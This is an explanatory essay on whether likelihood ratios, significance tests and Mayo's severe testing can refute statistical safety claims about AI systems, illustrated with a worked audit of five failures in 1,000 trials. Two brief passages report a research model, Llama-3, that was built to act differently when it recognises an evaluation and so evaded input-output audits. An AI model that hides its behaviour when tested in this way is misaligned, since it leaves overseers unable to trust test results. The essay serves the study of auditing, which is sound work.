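# Can likelihood-ratio methods falsify claims that AI systems are safe?

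## What would count as refuting a claim that an AI system is safe?

A safety claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a claim that a specified kind of failure does not occur, or occurs less often than a stated limit. A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses by measuring how much better one predicts the data than the other. An auditor usually has a single claim to judge and wants to know whether the evidence refutes it, so likelihood ratios may not be the right tool.

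A safety claim is often the main claim of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the format in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most capable AI models. Whether an auditor can use test results to refute a developer's safety claim depends a good deal on what sort of claim it is.

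### Kinds of safety claim

A rate claim sets a maximum failure rate, such as one failure in 1,000 tasks. Some safety cases contain such numbers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case whose top-level claim has a target of 1 in 10,000. The case has a table of "defeaters", or possible objections to its own argument, and one entry, still open, is that the target has no derivation or confidence assessment behind it. An auditor can test a number without knowing where it came from, but someone must first define what counts as a trial and what counts as a failure.

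A universal claim, such as "the system never gives out a user's password", allows no exceptions. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) state a version for systems that are expected to make some mistakes. It requires the system's average score to reach a threshold q on every group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of the total. With ε at 5% and q at 90%, the claim is that the system is right at least 90% of the time on every group that contains at least 5% of the inputs. Zhou and colleagues call a group below the threshold a failure mode, and note that finding one refutes the claim, but passing a targeted test suite does not certify it.

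A disposition claim is about what a system is inclined to do, including in situations no tester has set up. The usual example is that a model is not misaligned, meaning that it does not pursue goals its developers did not intend. Such claims rarely come with a number. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that, for the AI company's deployed models, the risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted. No count of failures separates the two ratings, and it is hard to say what test result would refute either.

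A model's behaviour is also a poor guide to its disposition when it can recognise a test. In *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers adapted Llama-3 to follow one policy when it detected signs of an evaluation and another otherwise. Standard audits that look only at inputs and outputs could not distinguish it from an aligned baseline, and more tests that it could recognise would not have helped. The researchers built the model to behave this way, so it is evidence that the problem is possible, but not that it is common.

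When safety claims are loosely stated, an unsupported claim is easily mistaken for a refuted one. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. The risk may still be very low, since a gap in an argument is not evidence that its conclusion is false.

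### Refutation by counterexample

A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Logicians call this inference modus tollens: if a claim rules out an observation and that observation occurs, the claim is false. Saint-Mont (2018), in *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests*, puts this in terms of probability. If a hypothesis gives an observation a probability of exactly zero and the observation occurs, the hypothesis is certainly false. In the same way, one genuine transcript in which an AI system hands over a password refutes the claim that it never does so, though no number of clean transcripts could prove that claim.

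One failure does not refute the claim that a system fails on "at most one in 1,000 tasks". The claim is about the system's underlying failure rate, and a system with a rate of exactly 0.1% will fail two or more times in about 26% of runs of 1,000 tasks. No higher number of failures logically contradicts the claim either. At that rate, even 1,000 failures in 1,000 tasks has a probability above zero, though it is only 1 in 10^3,000. Genin and Kelly (2017) show in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* that a random sample is often logically compatible with every hypothesis under consideration.

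To refute the universal claim that Zhou and colleagues formulate, an auditor has to refute a rate claim about one group of inputs. One wrong answer does not show that a system's average on the group is below 90%, because a system that is right 90% of the time still gives a wrong answer one time in ten. Strictly deductive falsification therefore works only on claims that a system never does something, and a developer would be rash to make many of those.

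### Popper on statistical claims

The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability the mark of empirical science, so statistical claims were a problem for him, as he admitted. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; first published in German in 1934), he considers a coin that lands the same way on every toss. Anyone would give up the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Yet a fair coin has a nonzero probability of producing even a very long run, so no finite series of tosses contradicts the hypothesis. Popper concluded that, strictly speaking, probability statements are not falsifiable.

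Physicists do discard probability hypotheses, and Popper made sense of this by proposing a methodological rule that we should never explain a reproducible regularity as an accumulation of accidents. The molecules in a small volume of gas could, by chance, all briefly gather in one part of it. A physicist who saw this could not make it happen again, and so could never tell whether the observation was a mistake. But Popper held that a deviation that recurs whenever someone repeats the experiment does falsify the probability estimate. In the book's chapter on *Falsifiability*, he adds that a few stray results are not enough. The critic must also propose a "falsifying hypothesis", a low-level general statement that describes the effect and has itself stood up to tests. For an auditor, that might be "about one task in 200 fails", checked on a fresh batch of tasks.

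Two cases that the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo discusses fit this rule well. In December 2015, physicists had early signs of a new particle that would have falsified the Standard Model of particle physics, but the signal faded as more data came in, Mayo recounts in *If you think it's a scandal to be without statistical falsification* (2016). Scientists did reject the doctrine that all infectious agents contain nucleic acid. Stanley Prusiner's preparations of the agent behind kuru (a fatal brain disease) and related diseases kept showing protein and no nucleic acid. Prusiner at first suspected a mistake, but the result persisted, and experimenters eventually confirmed it by transmitting disease to animals. Mayo (2018) observes in *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* that it is still logically possible that nucleic acid is somehow involved. She thinks that interesting scientific hypotheses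 can hardly ever be refuted deductively, and that scientists still need reliable rules for falsifying them.

Popper's rule needs a cutoff for how improbable a result must be before the auditor stops attributing it to chance, but he declined to give a number. The choice hardly matters in the physics he had in mind, because a gas has so many molecular collisions that a tenfold change in the cutoff barely moves the range of values that the hypothesis allows. It does matter to an auditor with 1,000 trials. If the true failure rate is exactly 0.1%, four or more failures occur in 1.9% of runs. An auditor who neglects probabilities below 5% will therefore reject the developer's claim after four failures, while one who neglects only those below 1% will keep it.

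A developer can also blame a bad result on something other than the claim, such as a grader who misread the answers or test tasks that were unlike the real ones. Popper's advice, also in *Falsifiability*, was to accept such an added hypothesis only if it makes the whole position more testable. By that rule, "the grader got those five wrong" is acceptable only if the developer then hands the five transcripts to a second grader.

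### Five failures, or none, in 1,000 trials

Suppose the developer claims that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, and the auditor runs 1,000 independent trials. The auditor might see five failures (result A) or no failures (result B). The probability of each result depends on the true failure rate.

| True failure rate | Probability of result A (5 failures) | Probability of result B (no failures) |
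|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.05% | 0.016% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 0.305% | 37% |
| 0.2% | 3.6% | 14% |
| 0.5% | 17.6% | 0.67% |

"The failure rate is exactly 0.1%" is a simple hypothesis, because it fixes the probability of every possible result. The developer's claim is a composite hypothesis, because it includes a simple hypothesis for every rate from zero up to 0.1%.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data the auditor obtained. On result A, the likelihood of "exactly 0.1%" is 0.00305 and that of "exactly 0.5%" is 0.176. The likelihood ratio, which is one divided by the other, is about 58 in favour of 0.5%. On result B, the ratio is about 55 in favour of 0.1%. The composite claim has no single likelihood; on result B it is between 0.37 and 1, depending on which of the permitted rates is true.

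A small likelihood means little on its own. Suppose only the 412th of 1,000 trials fails. If the failure rate is 0.1%, the probability of that exact record is 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.00037. This is smaller than the 0.00305 for result A, even though one failure in 1,000 is the expected number at that rate. A more detailed record is less probable under every hypothesis. Saint-Mont makes a similar objection using a distribution in which all outcomes are equally improbable, so no outcome gives a reason to drop the hypothesis. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem. Recording the positions of the five failures in result A divides both likelihoods by the number of possible arrangements, about 8.25 trillion, so the ratio stays at 58.

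In a statistical test, the auditor instead chooses a null hypothesis, which the test may reject, and sets the rejection rule in advance. Suppose the null hypothesis is the developer's claim, and the auditor will reject it after four or more failures. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis. With this rule, its probability is at most 1.9%, reached when the true rate is exactly 0.1%, and is lower for every smaller rate. A type II error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis. If the true rate is 0.5%, the auditor makes this error about 26% of the time, by seeing three or fewer failures. If the true rate is 0.11%, just above the claimed limit, the auditor makes it about 97% of the time.

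By this rule, result A rejects the claim. Result B does not reject it, but it is far from proving it, since a system that fails twice as often as the developer allows will still get through 1,000 trials without a failure 14% of the time. Genin and Kelly make this asymmetry exact. They call a hypothesis statistically verifiable if, for any error rate an investigator chooses, there is a series of tests that wrongly accepts it no more often than that and, when it is true, becomes practically certain to accept it given enough data. A hypothesis is refutable if its denial is verifiable. By their main theorem, "at most 0.1%" is refutable but not verifiable, because no finite sample separates a rate of exactly 0.1% from rates slightly above it, while "below 0.1%" is verifiable but not refutable. With either wording, an auditor needs enormous samples to tell apart rates close to the limit.

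Result A looks bad for the developer because it is 58 times more probable at a rate of 0.5% than at the highest rate the claim permits, and even less probable at the lower rates the claim also covers. But the factor of 58 compares two hypotheses, and the statistician Richard Royall denied that data can be evidence against one hypothesis taken alone. Mayo, who asks instead how severely a test has probed a claim, holds that reporting one hypothesis as more likely than another falsifies nothing. She argues that someone who wants to falsify claims with likelihoods must add a rule for doing so and show that the rule does not often go wrong.

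## Can a likelihood ratio count against a single claim?

Royall's denial follows from a rule that the philosopher Ian Hacking stated in 1965 and named the law of likelihood. If one simple hypothesis gives an observed result a higher probability than another does, the result is evidence for the first over the second, and the likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. The law requires two hypotheses, but an auditor usually has only one.

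*Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle* (Mayo-Wilson and Saraf, 2020) splits the law of likelihood into two. The weak law is only that data favour the hypothesis that made them more probable. Under the strong law, the size of the ratio also measures how strongly the data favour it. Both differ from the likelihood principle, which concerns when two sets of data carry the same evidence. An auditor could accept the weak law and still doubt that a ratio of 58 has any fixed meaning, as Hacking himself later did.

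### Belief, action and evidence

Royall built an account of statistical evidence on the law of likelihood, mainly in a 1997 book. He separated three questions about an observation: what to believe now, what to do now, and how to interpret the observation as evidence for one hypothesis against another. Rohde's lecture notes *Statistics, Likelihood and Evidence* (2004), which follow Royall closely, illustrate these questions with a medical test that is positive for 95% of people who have a disease and 2% of people who do not.

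After a positive test result, a doctor might conclude that the patient probably does not have the disease, that the patient should be treated anyway, and that the result is evidence of the disease. All three conclusions can be right at once. The first is right if fewer than about 2.1% of such patients had the disease before testing. The second also depends on that share of patients, and on how bad it is to leave a sick patient untreated or to treat a healthy one. The third depends on neither, because a positive result is 47.5 times as probable with the disease as without it.

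Royall used the likelihood ratio to answer the question about evidence. He left belief to Bayesian methods, which start from a probability for each hypothesis before the data come in, and action to tests with controlled long-run error rates. So an auditor's report that result A favours a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 0.1% does not settle whether anyone should believe that the system breaks its limit, or whether the developer should withdraw it.

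Royall used two urns to give the ratio a scale. One holds only white balls, and the other holds equal numbers of white and red balls. Someone draws repeatedly from one urn, putting each ball back, and gets only white balls. A white ball is certain from the first urn and has a probability of one half from the second, so each draw doubles the ratio in favour of the first. Three white balls in a row give a ratio of 8, which Royall called fairly strong evidence, and five give 32, which he called strong. The ratio of 58 from result A is equivalent to almost six white balls in a row.

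### Rejecting a claim without a rival

Royall wrote in 2004 that observations "have no valid interpretation as evidence in relation to the single hypothesis", a line Mayo quotes in a critical blog post, *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)*. Royall's main target was the form of significance test that the statistician Ronald Fisher popularized in the 1920s. Fisher's test needs only a null hypothesis. The tester calculates a p-value, the probability under the null hypothesis of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and counts a small p-value against the hypothesis. For result A and a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, the p-value is 0.36%.

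Royall objected that a result that is improbable under a claim may be even more improbable under its rivals. Rohde gives an example with 30 trials and two hypotheses, that the probability of success is one quarter and that it is three quarters. A test at the 5% level rejects a probability of one quarter after 12 or more successes, but 12 successes are 729 times more probable under that hypothesis than under the other. Fifteen successes have a p-value of about 0.3% under the first hypothesis, but they are equally probable under both.

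A defender of significance tests would say that 15 successes in 30 trials point to a rate of about one half, and that both hypotheses are probably wrong. Royall could agree, since this answer compares them with a third hypothesis. But he would not allow anyone to drop the first hypothesis before naming a better one. Popper's view is partly similar, since he required a "falsifying hypothesis", such as "about one task in 200 fails". But he thought that a critic who had tested such a hypothesis could reject the original claim. On Royall's account, the critic has shown only that the claim predicts the data worse than that rival does.

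Modus tollens is the valid inference by which a black swan refutes "all swans are white". In a related argument, the philosopher Elliott Sober rejected its probabilistic version, which concludes that a claim is probably false when a result occurs that would be very improbable if the claim were true. He rejected it however small the probability, because a fair lottery makes every possible winning number very improbable. In 2008 he wrote that significance tests "do not provide a good rule for rejection" because they do not contrast the null hypothesis with alternatives. Mayo quotes and disputes this passage in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019).

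A claim that allows no exceptions, such as "the system never gives out a password", is falsified by one transcript in which the system gives out a password. The claim assigns that transcript zero probability, so the likelihood ratio is infinite in favour of any rival claim that assigns it a positive probability. Royall and Sober's objection therefore applies only to claims that tolerate some failures.

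### The trick deck

Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck and turns over the ace of diamonds. The probability of that card is 1 in 52 if the deck is normal and 1 if it is a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds. By the law of likelihood, the draw favours the trick deck over the normal one by a ratio of 52, well past Royall's benchmark for strong evidence. Any other card would have favoured a deck made up only of that card by the same ratio, so even if the deck is normal, there will always be strong evidence for some trick deck over it. The statistician George Barnard raised this sort of difficulty against Hacking in 1972, writing that there is always a rival hypothesis "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did".

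Royall himself described the trick deck in 1997, and he thought that people who find it disturbing confuse evidence with belief. Someone who sees the ace and still believes the deck is normal has a strong prior belief that trick decks are rare, and one card is too little to overcome it. He also pointed out that the ace favours the trick deck over the normal deck but is not evidence against the normal deck taken alone.

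A calculation in Rohde's notes supports his case. Suppose a normal deck has prior probability π, and the remaining 1 − π is divided equally among the 52 possible trick decks. Drawing the ace of diamonds rules out 51 of the trick decks, and the remaining one now has probability 1 − π, so the probability of a normal deck is still π. The likelihood ratio of 52 is correct for comparing the deck made up entirely of aces of diamonds with the normal deck, but that trick deck started with only 1/52 of the trick-deck probability, so the two factors cancel.

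In her post *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, Mayo argues that a low prior cannot be relied on to block a hypothesis built to fit the data, because the hypothesis may be perfectly believable. Relying on belief also leaves criticism to the person most likely to favour the conclusion. The philosopher Greg Gandenberger, who accepts the likelihood principle, conceded part of this in a comment on the post, writing that likelihoods alone cannot provide a good rule for what to commit oneself to.

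After result A, an auditor can easily produce a trick deck by hypothesizing that the system was bound to fail on those five tasks and succeed on the other 995. This hypothesis gives the exact record of the 1,000 trials a probability of 1, about 47 trillion times the probability under a constant failure rate of 0.5%. Michael Lew, another commenter on Mayo's post, replied to this kind of example that likelihoods are comparable only within one statistical model, and that a hypothesis with a separate outcome for every trial lies outside a model with a single rate. A third commenter asked what stops anyone from widening the model. Lew's restriction keeps the trick deck out of an audit, but the auditor must first choose a model, and the law of likelihood does not provide grounds for that choice.

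### Five failures against six rivals

Even in the simplest model, with independent trials and one failure rate, the conclusion about the developer's limit depends on the rate it is compared with. The table compares the 0.1% limit with six other rates, using result A.

| Rival failure rate | Rate that predicts result A better | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 19 |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 12 |
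| 0.5% | 0.5% | 58 |
| 1% | 1% | 12 |
| 2% | 0.1% | 62 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 17 trillion |

Five failures in 1,000 trials are strong evidence against the developer's limit of 0.1% if the rival rate is 0.5%. They are about equally strong evidence for 0.1% if the rival is 2%, and if the rival is 5%, they favor 0.1% by a factor of about 17 trillion. The result is more likely under any rate between 0.1% and about 1.4% than under the developer's limit, and less likely under any higher rate. An auditor who had planned only to check for a dangerous rate of 2% would have to report that five failures support the developer, even though only one would be expected at 0.1%.

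Under Royall's account, the auditor can still report that result A is at least 58 times as probable under a rate of 0.5% as under any rate the developer's claim permits. The auditor can also report Royall's support interval, which contains every rate whose likelihood is within a chosen factor of the highest. For result A, the interval is 0.17% to 1.10% with a factor of 8 and 0.12% to 1.33% with a factor of 32, and the developer's limit is outside both.

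Most readers would rightly take such a report as bad news for the claim, but it does not establish that the claim is false. For Royall, that conclusion is a matter of belief and needs prior probabilities. Nor does the report establish a weaker statement that an auditor would very much like to make, that the evidence favours "above 0.1%" over "at most 0.1%".

### Nine successes among 17 patients

Both of those hypotheses are composite, which creates a problem that Rohde illustrates with five trials that all fail. This result is 7.6 times as probable with a success rate of one quarter as with a rate of one half, and 32 times as probable with one half as with three quarters. But the law of likelihood cannot settle whether the data favour "one half" over "either one quarter or three quarters", because the second hypothesis does not give the result a single probability.

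In Royall's example, a new treatment worked for 9 of 17 patients in a trial, while the old treatment worked for about 20% of patients. A standard test of a success rate of "at most 20%" against "above 20%" rejects the first hypothesis at any significance level greater than 0.003, which statisticians conventionally read as very strong evidence for the second. Royall disagreed because some success rates in the rejected hypothesis predict the data better than some in the favoured one. For example, "above 20%" includes a success rate of 90%, and 9 successes among 17 patients are 22 times more probable at 20% than at 90%.

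He allowed only comparisons between particular rates. The result is about 89 times as probable if the success rate is 50% as if it is 20%, and the ratio is larger still for rates below 20%. The result is also at least 22 times as probable at 50% as at any rate of 80% or more. The evidence for 80% over 20% is weak, with a ratio of 4.

Mayo, in *How likelihoodists exaggerate evidence from statistical tests* (2014), calls this kind of report misleading because the trial was meant to look for an improvement on 20%. She answers the point about 90% in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, arguing that rejecting "at most 20%" means inferring only that the rate is somewhat above 20%, and that nobody should take 9 successes in 17 as a sign that it is as high as 90%, or even 70%.

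Mayo seems to be right here. Royall's reading requires every rate in the favoured hypothesis to make the data more probable than every rate in the other does. In the audit, "above 0.1%" includes a failure rate of 100%, under which any run with even one success has zero probability. Only 1,000 failures in 1,000 trials could therefore support "above 0.1%" over "at most 0.1%". A rule that strict would make it practically impossible to find evidence that any system exceeds any limit.

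### Zhang's law for composite hypotheses

Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, derives a less demanding rule from two axioms. Under the first, the data support one hypothesis over another if even the worst-fitting member of the first hypothesis has a higher likelihood than the best-fitting member of the second. Royall had accepted something close to this. The second axiom requires logical consistency. If the data support a hypothesis over a rival, they also support any wider hypothesis that follows from it over that rival.

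The two axioms imply that the data support whichever composite hypothesis contains the member that best fits the data. The proof for result A takes three steps.

1. "Exactly 0.5%" has a likelihood of 0.176, and no rate in the developer's claim has a likelihood above 0.00305.
2. By the first axiom, the data therefore support "exactly 0.5%" over the claim.
3. If the rate is exactly 0.5%, it is above 0.1%, so by the second axiom the data support "above 0.1%" over the claim.

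Zhang measures the strength of the evidence by the generalised likelihood ratio, which is the highest likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the highest under the other. This choice does not follow from the axioms, and Zhang defends it only as the natural one. Bickel (2012), in *The Strength of Statistical Evidence for Composite Hypotheses*, reached the same ratio from the idea that people should judge a hypothesis by the best explanation it includes. For the 17 patients, the rate with the highest likelihood is 9/17, or 53%, among rates above 20%, and 20% itself among rates up to 20%. The ratio of these two likelihoods is 91. Zhang calls this a "direct, unambiguous and objective answer" to the trial's question.

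The most important part of Zhang's method for an auditor with a single claim is the default rival. This is the claim's complement, which consists of all the possibilities in the model that the claim excludes. By always comparing a claim with its complement, Zhang can speak of the evidence about one hypothesis, which Royall had said was impossible. The next table compares the developer's claim with its complement, "above 0.1%".

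| Failures in 1,000 trials | Generalised ratio | Hypothesis that the data support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (result B) | 2.7 | at most 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 | neither |
| 2 | 1.5 | above 0.1% |
| 3 | 3.7 | above 0.1% |
| 4 | 13 | above 0.1% |
| 5 (result A) | 58 | above 0.1% |

It takes four failures to reach a ratio of 8 against the claim, the same cutoff as in the rejection rule that kept the probability of a type I error below 2%. The two cutoffs are related because, as Zhang shows, the generalised ratio for evidence against a null hypothesis is essentially the statistic already used in likelihood ratio tests.

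Support for the claim is much harder to get. A run without failures favours a rate of 0.1% over 0.5% by a factor of 55, but it favours the claim over its complement by a factor of only 2.7, because the complement includes rates just above 0.1%, under which a clean run is almost as likely as it is at 0.1%. The developer would need about 2,080 trials without a failure to reach a ratio of 8, and about 3,465 to reach 32. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, more trials never settle the matter. Zhang shows that, in large samples, the ratio then keeps varying at random and is equally likely to favour either side.

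A claim with a single value does worse still. In a model where the rate can take any value, "exactly 0.1%" can never have a ratio above 1 against its complement, because there is always a rate next to it that fits the data as well or better. A claim that covers a range of values can have a ratio far above 1. In a trial that Zhang reanalyses, 83 of 88 children with a kidney cancer responded to chemotherapy and 69 of 76 responded to radiation. The hypothesis that chemotherapy's response rate was at most ten percentage points lower than radiation's had a ratio of 138 over its complement, while the hypothesis that chemotherapy was better had a ratio of 1.4. A developer's claim that a new model is at most slightly less safe than the last one has the same form as the first hypothesis.

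Zhang also calculates how much evidence a test provides when only its verdict is available, as is often the case with developers' published results. If a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects a claim, the generalised ratio against the claim is 20, but if it fails to reject, the ratio in the claim's favour is about 1.05. A developer who reports only that a test did not reject its safety claim has therefore given outsiders almost no evidence for that claim.

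### Objections from Royall and Blume

Royall and the biostatistician Jeffrey Blume had already given reasons for keeping composite hypotheses out, and Zhang answers them in turn.

Royall warned against presenting logical relations as statistical evidence. "The rate is 0.5% or 0.2%" is at least as probable as "the rate is 0.5%" whatever the data, so that advantage should not count as evidence. Zhang's law is consistent with this warning. On result A, 0.5% is the best-fitting rate in both hypotheses, so the ratio between them is 1. The wider hypothesis gains only when the data fit 0.2% better than 0.5%. The ratio can never favor the narrower hypothesis, and Zhang thinks any theory on which it could would be badly wrong.

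His other objection was that a composite hypothesis doesn't assign a definite probability to the data until someone adds a prior distribution over its members. The same result may raise the odds of "above 20%" against "at most 20%" with one prior and lower them with another. The direction is the same for all priors only when every member of one hypothesis gives the data a higher probability than every member of the other. Zhang replies that this shows that Bayesian methods are subjective, and has no bearing on whether there is an objective way to compare composite hypotheses.

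This reply is too quick. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf prove, for hypotheses with finitely many members, that all Bayesians agree on the direction of the evidence in exactly the case Royall described. That case is essentially Zhang's first axiom. The second axiom goes further, and in the cases it adds, reasonable people with different expectations can disagree about the direction of the evidence.

Blume's main complaint was that there is no unique way to give a composite hypothesis a likelihood, since one could take the highest likelihood among its members, the lowest, or some average. Zhang gives a good reason to reject the lowest, which could yield infinitely strong evidence against a hypothesis that is trivially true. An average needs weights from outside the data, which makes the method Bayesian. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (Evans, 2024) objects to the remaining option, the highest,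 on the grounds that it is often not a likelihood, because no hypothesis in the comparison gives the data that probability. In the audit, 0.176 is the probability of result A at a rate of 0.5%, not its probability given that the rate is above 0.1%, which is undefined without a prior.

Blume also thought that a graph of the likelihood for every rate was enough, without reducing it to one figure. That may be true for a statistician, but Zhang replies that clinical trials exist to decide particular questions, such as whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original, and people need to know whether the data support a yes. People judging a safety claim likewise need to know whether the data support it.

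### Refuting a claim or ranking it

Under Zhang's law, result A yields a ratio of 58 against the developer's claim, and the auditor doesn't have to pick a rival claim by hand. But the ratio still only ranks hypotheses. Zhang treats strength of evidence as a matter of degree and regards benchmarks such as 8 and 32 as aids to communication. Anyone who wants to declare the claim false at 32 has to add that rule and justify it.

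The ranking also holds only within the assumed model. The complement of "at most 0.1%" should include every way the claim could be wrong, but the calculation includes only higher rates in a model with independent trials and one common failure rate. If the 1,000 tasks were 200 groups of five near-identical prompts, and all five failures fell in one group, the auditor would have one failure in 200 independent trials, and the ratio against the claim would fall from 58 to about 2.3. If the system recognises tests and behaves differently in them, as the specially trained Llama-3 model did, a run without failures will favour the claim over its complement even though the system often fails in use.

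A richer model does not solve this problem. Vieland (2016) points out in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* that a maximised ratio grows with the number of parameters free to fit the data, so part of it reflects the maximising and not the evidence. The trick deck is an extreme case. Suppose one model contains the normal deck and all 52 trick decks, and the claim is "this deck is normal". Its complement is "this is some trick deck", and whichever card is drawn, one of the trick decks gives it a probability of 1. Every draw from a normal deck therefore yields a ratio of 52 against the claim that it is normal. Royall could say that the ace was no evidence against the normal deck alone, but that defence is not available with Zhang's default rival.

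The generalised ratio can also be very large when the rate is only slightly above the limit. In one of Rohde's examples there are 20,500 successes in 100,000 trials. The generalised ratio for "above 20%" over "at most 20%" is about 2,350, far more than the 91 from the trial with 17 patients. But the best estimate is 20.5%, and the data are nearly 2,000 times more probable at that rate than at 21%. The data are therefore very strong evidence that the rate is above 20%, and also that it is only slightly above. An auditor with a very large test set could similarly get an enormous ratio against a developer who had exceeded the limit by a trivial amount, and should report the estimate beside the ratio.

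Unlike ratios between two fixed rates, generalised ratios do not multiply across independent sets of data. *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* (2015) counts this as a drawback of Zhang's law, and Vieland regards it as a serious fault. Suppose a second auditor finds two failures in another 1,000 trials. Alone, that result gives a ratio of 1.5 against the claim, so both audits count against it. But the pooled data, seven failures in 2,000 trials, give a ratio of 44, less than the 58 from the first audit.

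Vieland objects that strong evidence followed by weaker evidence on the same side should add up to stronger evidence. There is a reasonable explanation for why it doesn't here. Two failures in 1,000 favour a failure rate of 0.1% over 0.5%, so the second audit weakens the case for 0.5%, the rival that made the first audit look so damning. Still, readers need the counts to combine the audits, because the two published ratios are not enough.

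These problems reflect a doubt that Hacking raised in 1972, in a review of a book on likelihood by the statistician A. W. F. Edwards. He knew of no compelling argument that the same ratio "means the same" in two unrelated problems. In his example, an army captures an enemy tank with the serial number 2176 and knows that the numbers start at 1. This capture is about 1.4 times as probable if there are 2,176 tanks as it is if there are 3,000. A physicist measuring the spacing of a grating could find exactly the same ratio between two hypotheses, but Hacking felt no inclination to call the support equal. Evans similarly objects that Royall's benchmarks of 8 and 32 presuppose a universal scale of evidence that nobody has established.

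When both hypotheses are simple, the likelihood ratio is the factor by which the data multiply the odds between them, whatever the odds were before, so a ratio of 58 changes the odds by the same factor in every problem. Rohde compares the ratio to a unit of heat. This does not carry over to composite hypotheses, as *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology* (2023) acknowledges while using Zhang's law, because the change in the odds then depends on the prior. For example, an auditor who thinks the failure rate is either 0.1% or, if the developer is wrong, something like 5% should be more confident in the developer's claim after five failures than before.

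## What does severe testing require before a claim is refuted or supported?

Unlike Zhang's ratio, significance tests provide a cutoff for calling the claim false and a reason to trust it. The cutoff is trustworthy because it rarely leads testers to reject a true hypothesis. Mayo's theory of severe testing builds on these tests to address what a tester may infer from a rejection and when surviving a test gives a claim any support.

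### How a test rejects a single hypothesis

To calculate a p-value, the tester needs a test statistic, a number that grows as the data move away from what the null hypothesis predicts. In the audit, this can be the number of failures. If the null hypothesis covers a range of rates, the tester calculates the p-value at the boundary of the range, where it is highest. Result A's p-value is 0.36% at a failure rate of 0.1% and about 0.02% at a rate of 0.05%. Result A therefore counts against the whole claim, and the tester doesn't need a prior distribution over the permitted rates.

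Sober objects that a fair lottery makes every winning number improbable. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, makes the same point about the exact values of continuous measurements. Significance tests partly answer this objection because they reject a hypothesis only if the result falls in a set chosen beforehand. A fair lottery produces a number from that set only as often as the tester has agreed to tolerate. But the tester must still choose the set, which requires some idea of how the lottery might be rigged.

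The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson added an explicit alternative hypothesis to significance testing. Without one, nobody can calculate the probability of a type II error. Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, recounts that the addition dismayed Fisher, who accused them of mental confusion. Spanos (2024), in *How the Post-Data Severity Converts Testing Results into Evidence*, sets out their two rules for choosing the hypotheses. First, the null and the alternative must together cover every value in the model, so that the truth cannot lie outside both. Second, the type I error should be the more serious mistake, because the tester limits its probability first. Neyman and Pearson compared this to a criminal trial, where the null hypothesis is "not guilty" because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

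Royall objects that 12 successes in 30 trials lead a test to reject a success probability of one quarter, even though they favour one quarter over three quarters. The requirement that the hypotheses together cover every possible value addresses this objection. Neyman and Pearson would test "at most one quarter" against "above one quarter", so a rejection means only that the probability is above one quarter and gives no support to three quarters.

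The rule about the worse mistake determines who bears the burden of proof in an audit. If the null hypothesis is "at most 0.1%", the auditor presumes that the developer's claim is true. An auditor who thinks it worse to pass a dangerous system should start from "at least 0.1%" and make the developer refute it. Some regulators already work this way. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* describes rules that require a company to show that a new drug matches the standard one, or that a native plant in a restored habitat has returned to its earlier density. Under the reversed test, result B has a p-value of 0.37, so the developer's system does not pass.

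Mayo treats the rejection of a null hypothesis as a statistical form of Popper's falsification. If the hypothesis would very probably have passed the test were it true, but the result goes against it, the tester has evidence that it is false. Like Fisher, she does not think one small p-value is enough. Until someone has checked the statistical model's assumptions, she calls the result only an "indication". By that standard, result A is an indication that the system exceeds its limit, and the auditor should next check that the trials were independent and run a new batch.

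### The two conditions

A bare rejection doesn't distinguish a narrow failure from an overwhelming one. The rule "reject after four or more failures" gives the same verdict for four failures as for 400. Severity measures how well a test has probed a particular claim, given the result. Mayo sets two conditions for data to support a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and if the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed less well with the claim. That probability is the severity with which the claim has passed. Because severity depends on the claim and the result as well as the test, Mayo's blog post *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* warns against calling a test severe in itself.

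Her standard example is a plant whose cooling system should keep the mean temperature of its discharged water at or below 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Inspectors take 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 10, so the standard error of their average is 1. They decide to reject "at most 150" if the average reaches 152, which happens about 2% of the time when the true mean is 150. The average is exactly 152, so they reject. The claim "above 150" passes with a severity of 0.98, because the average would have been below 152 at least 98% of the time if the true mean were 150 or less.

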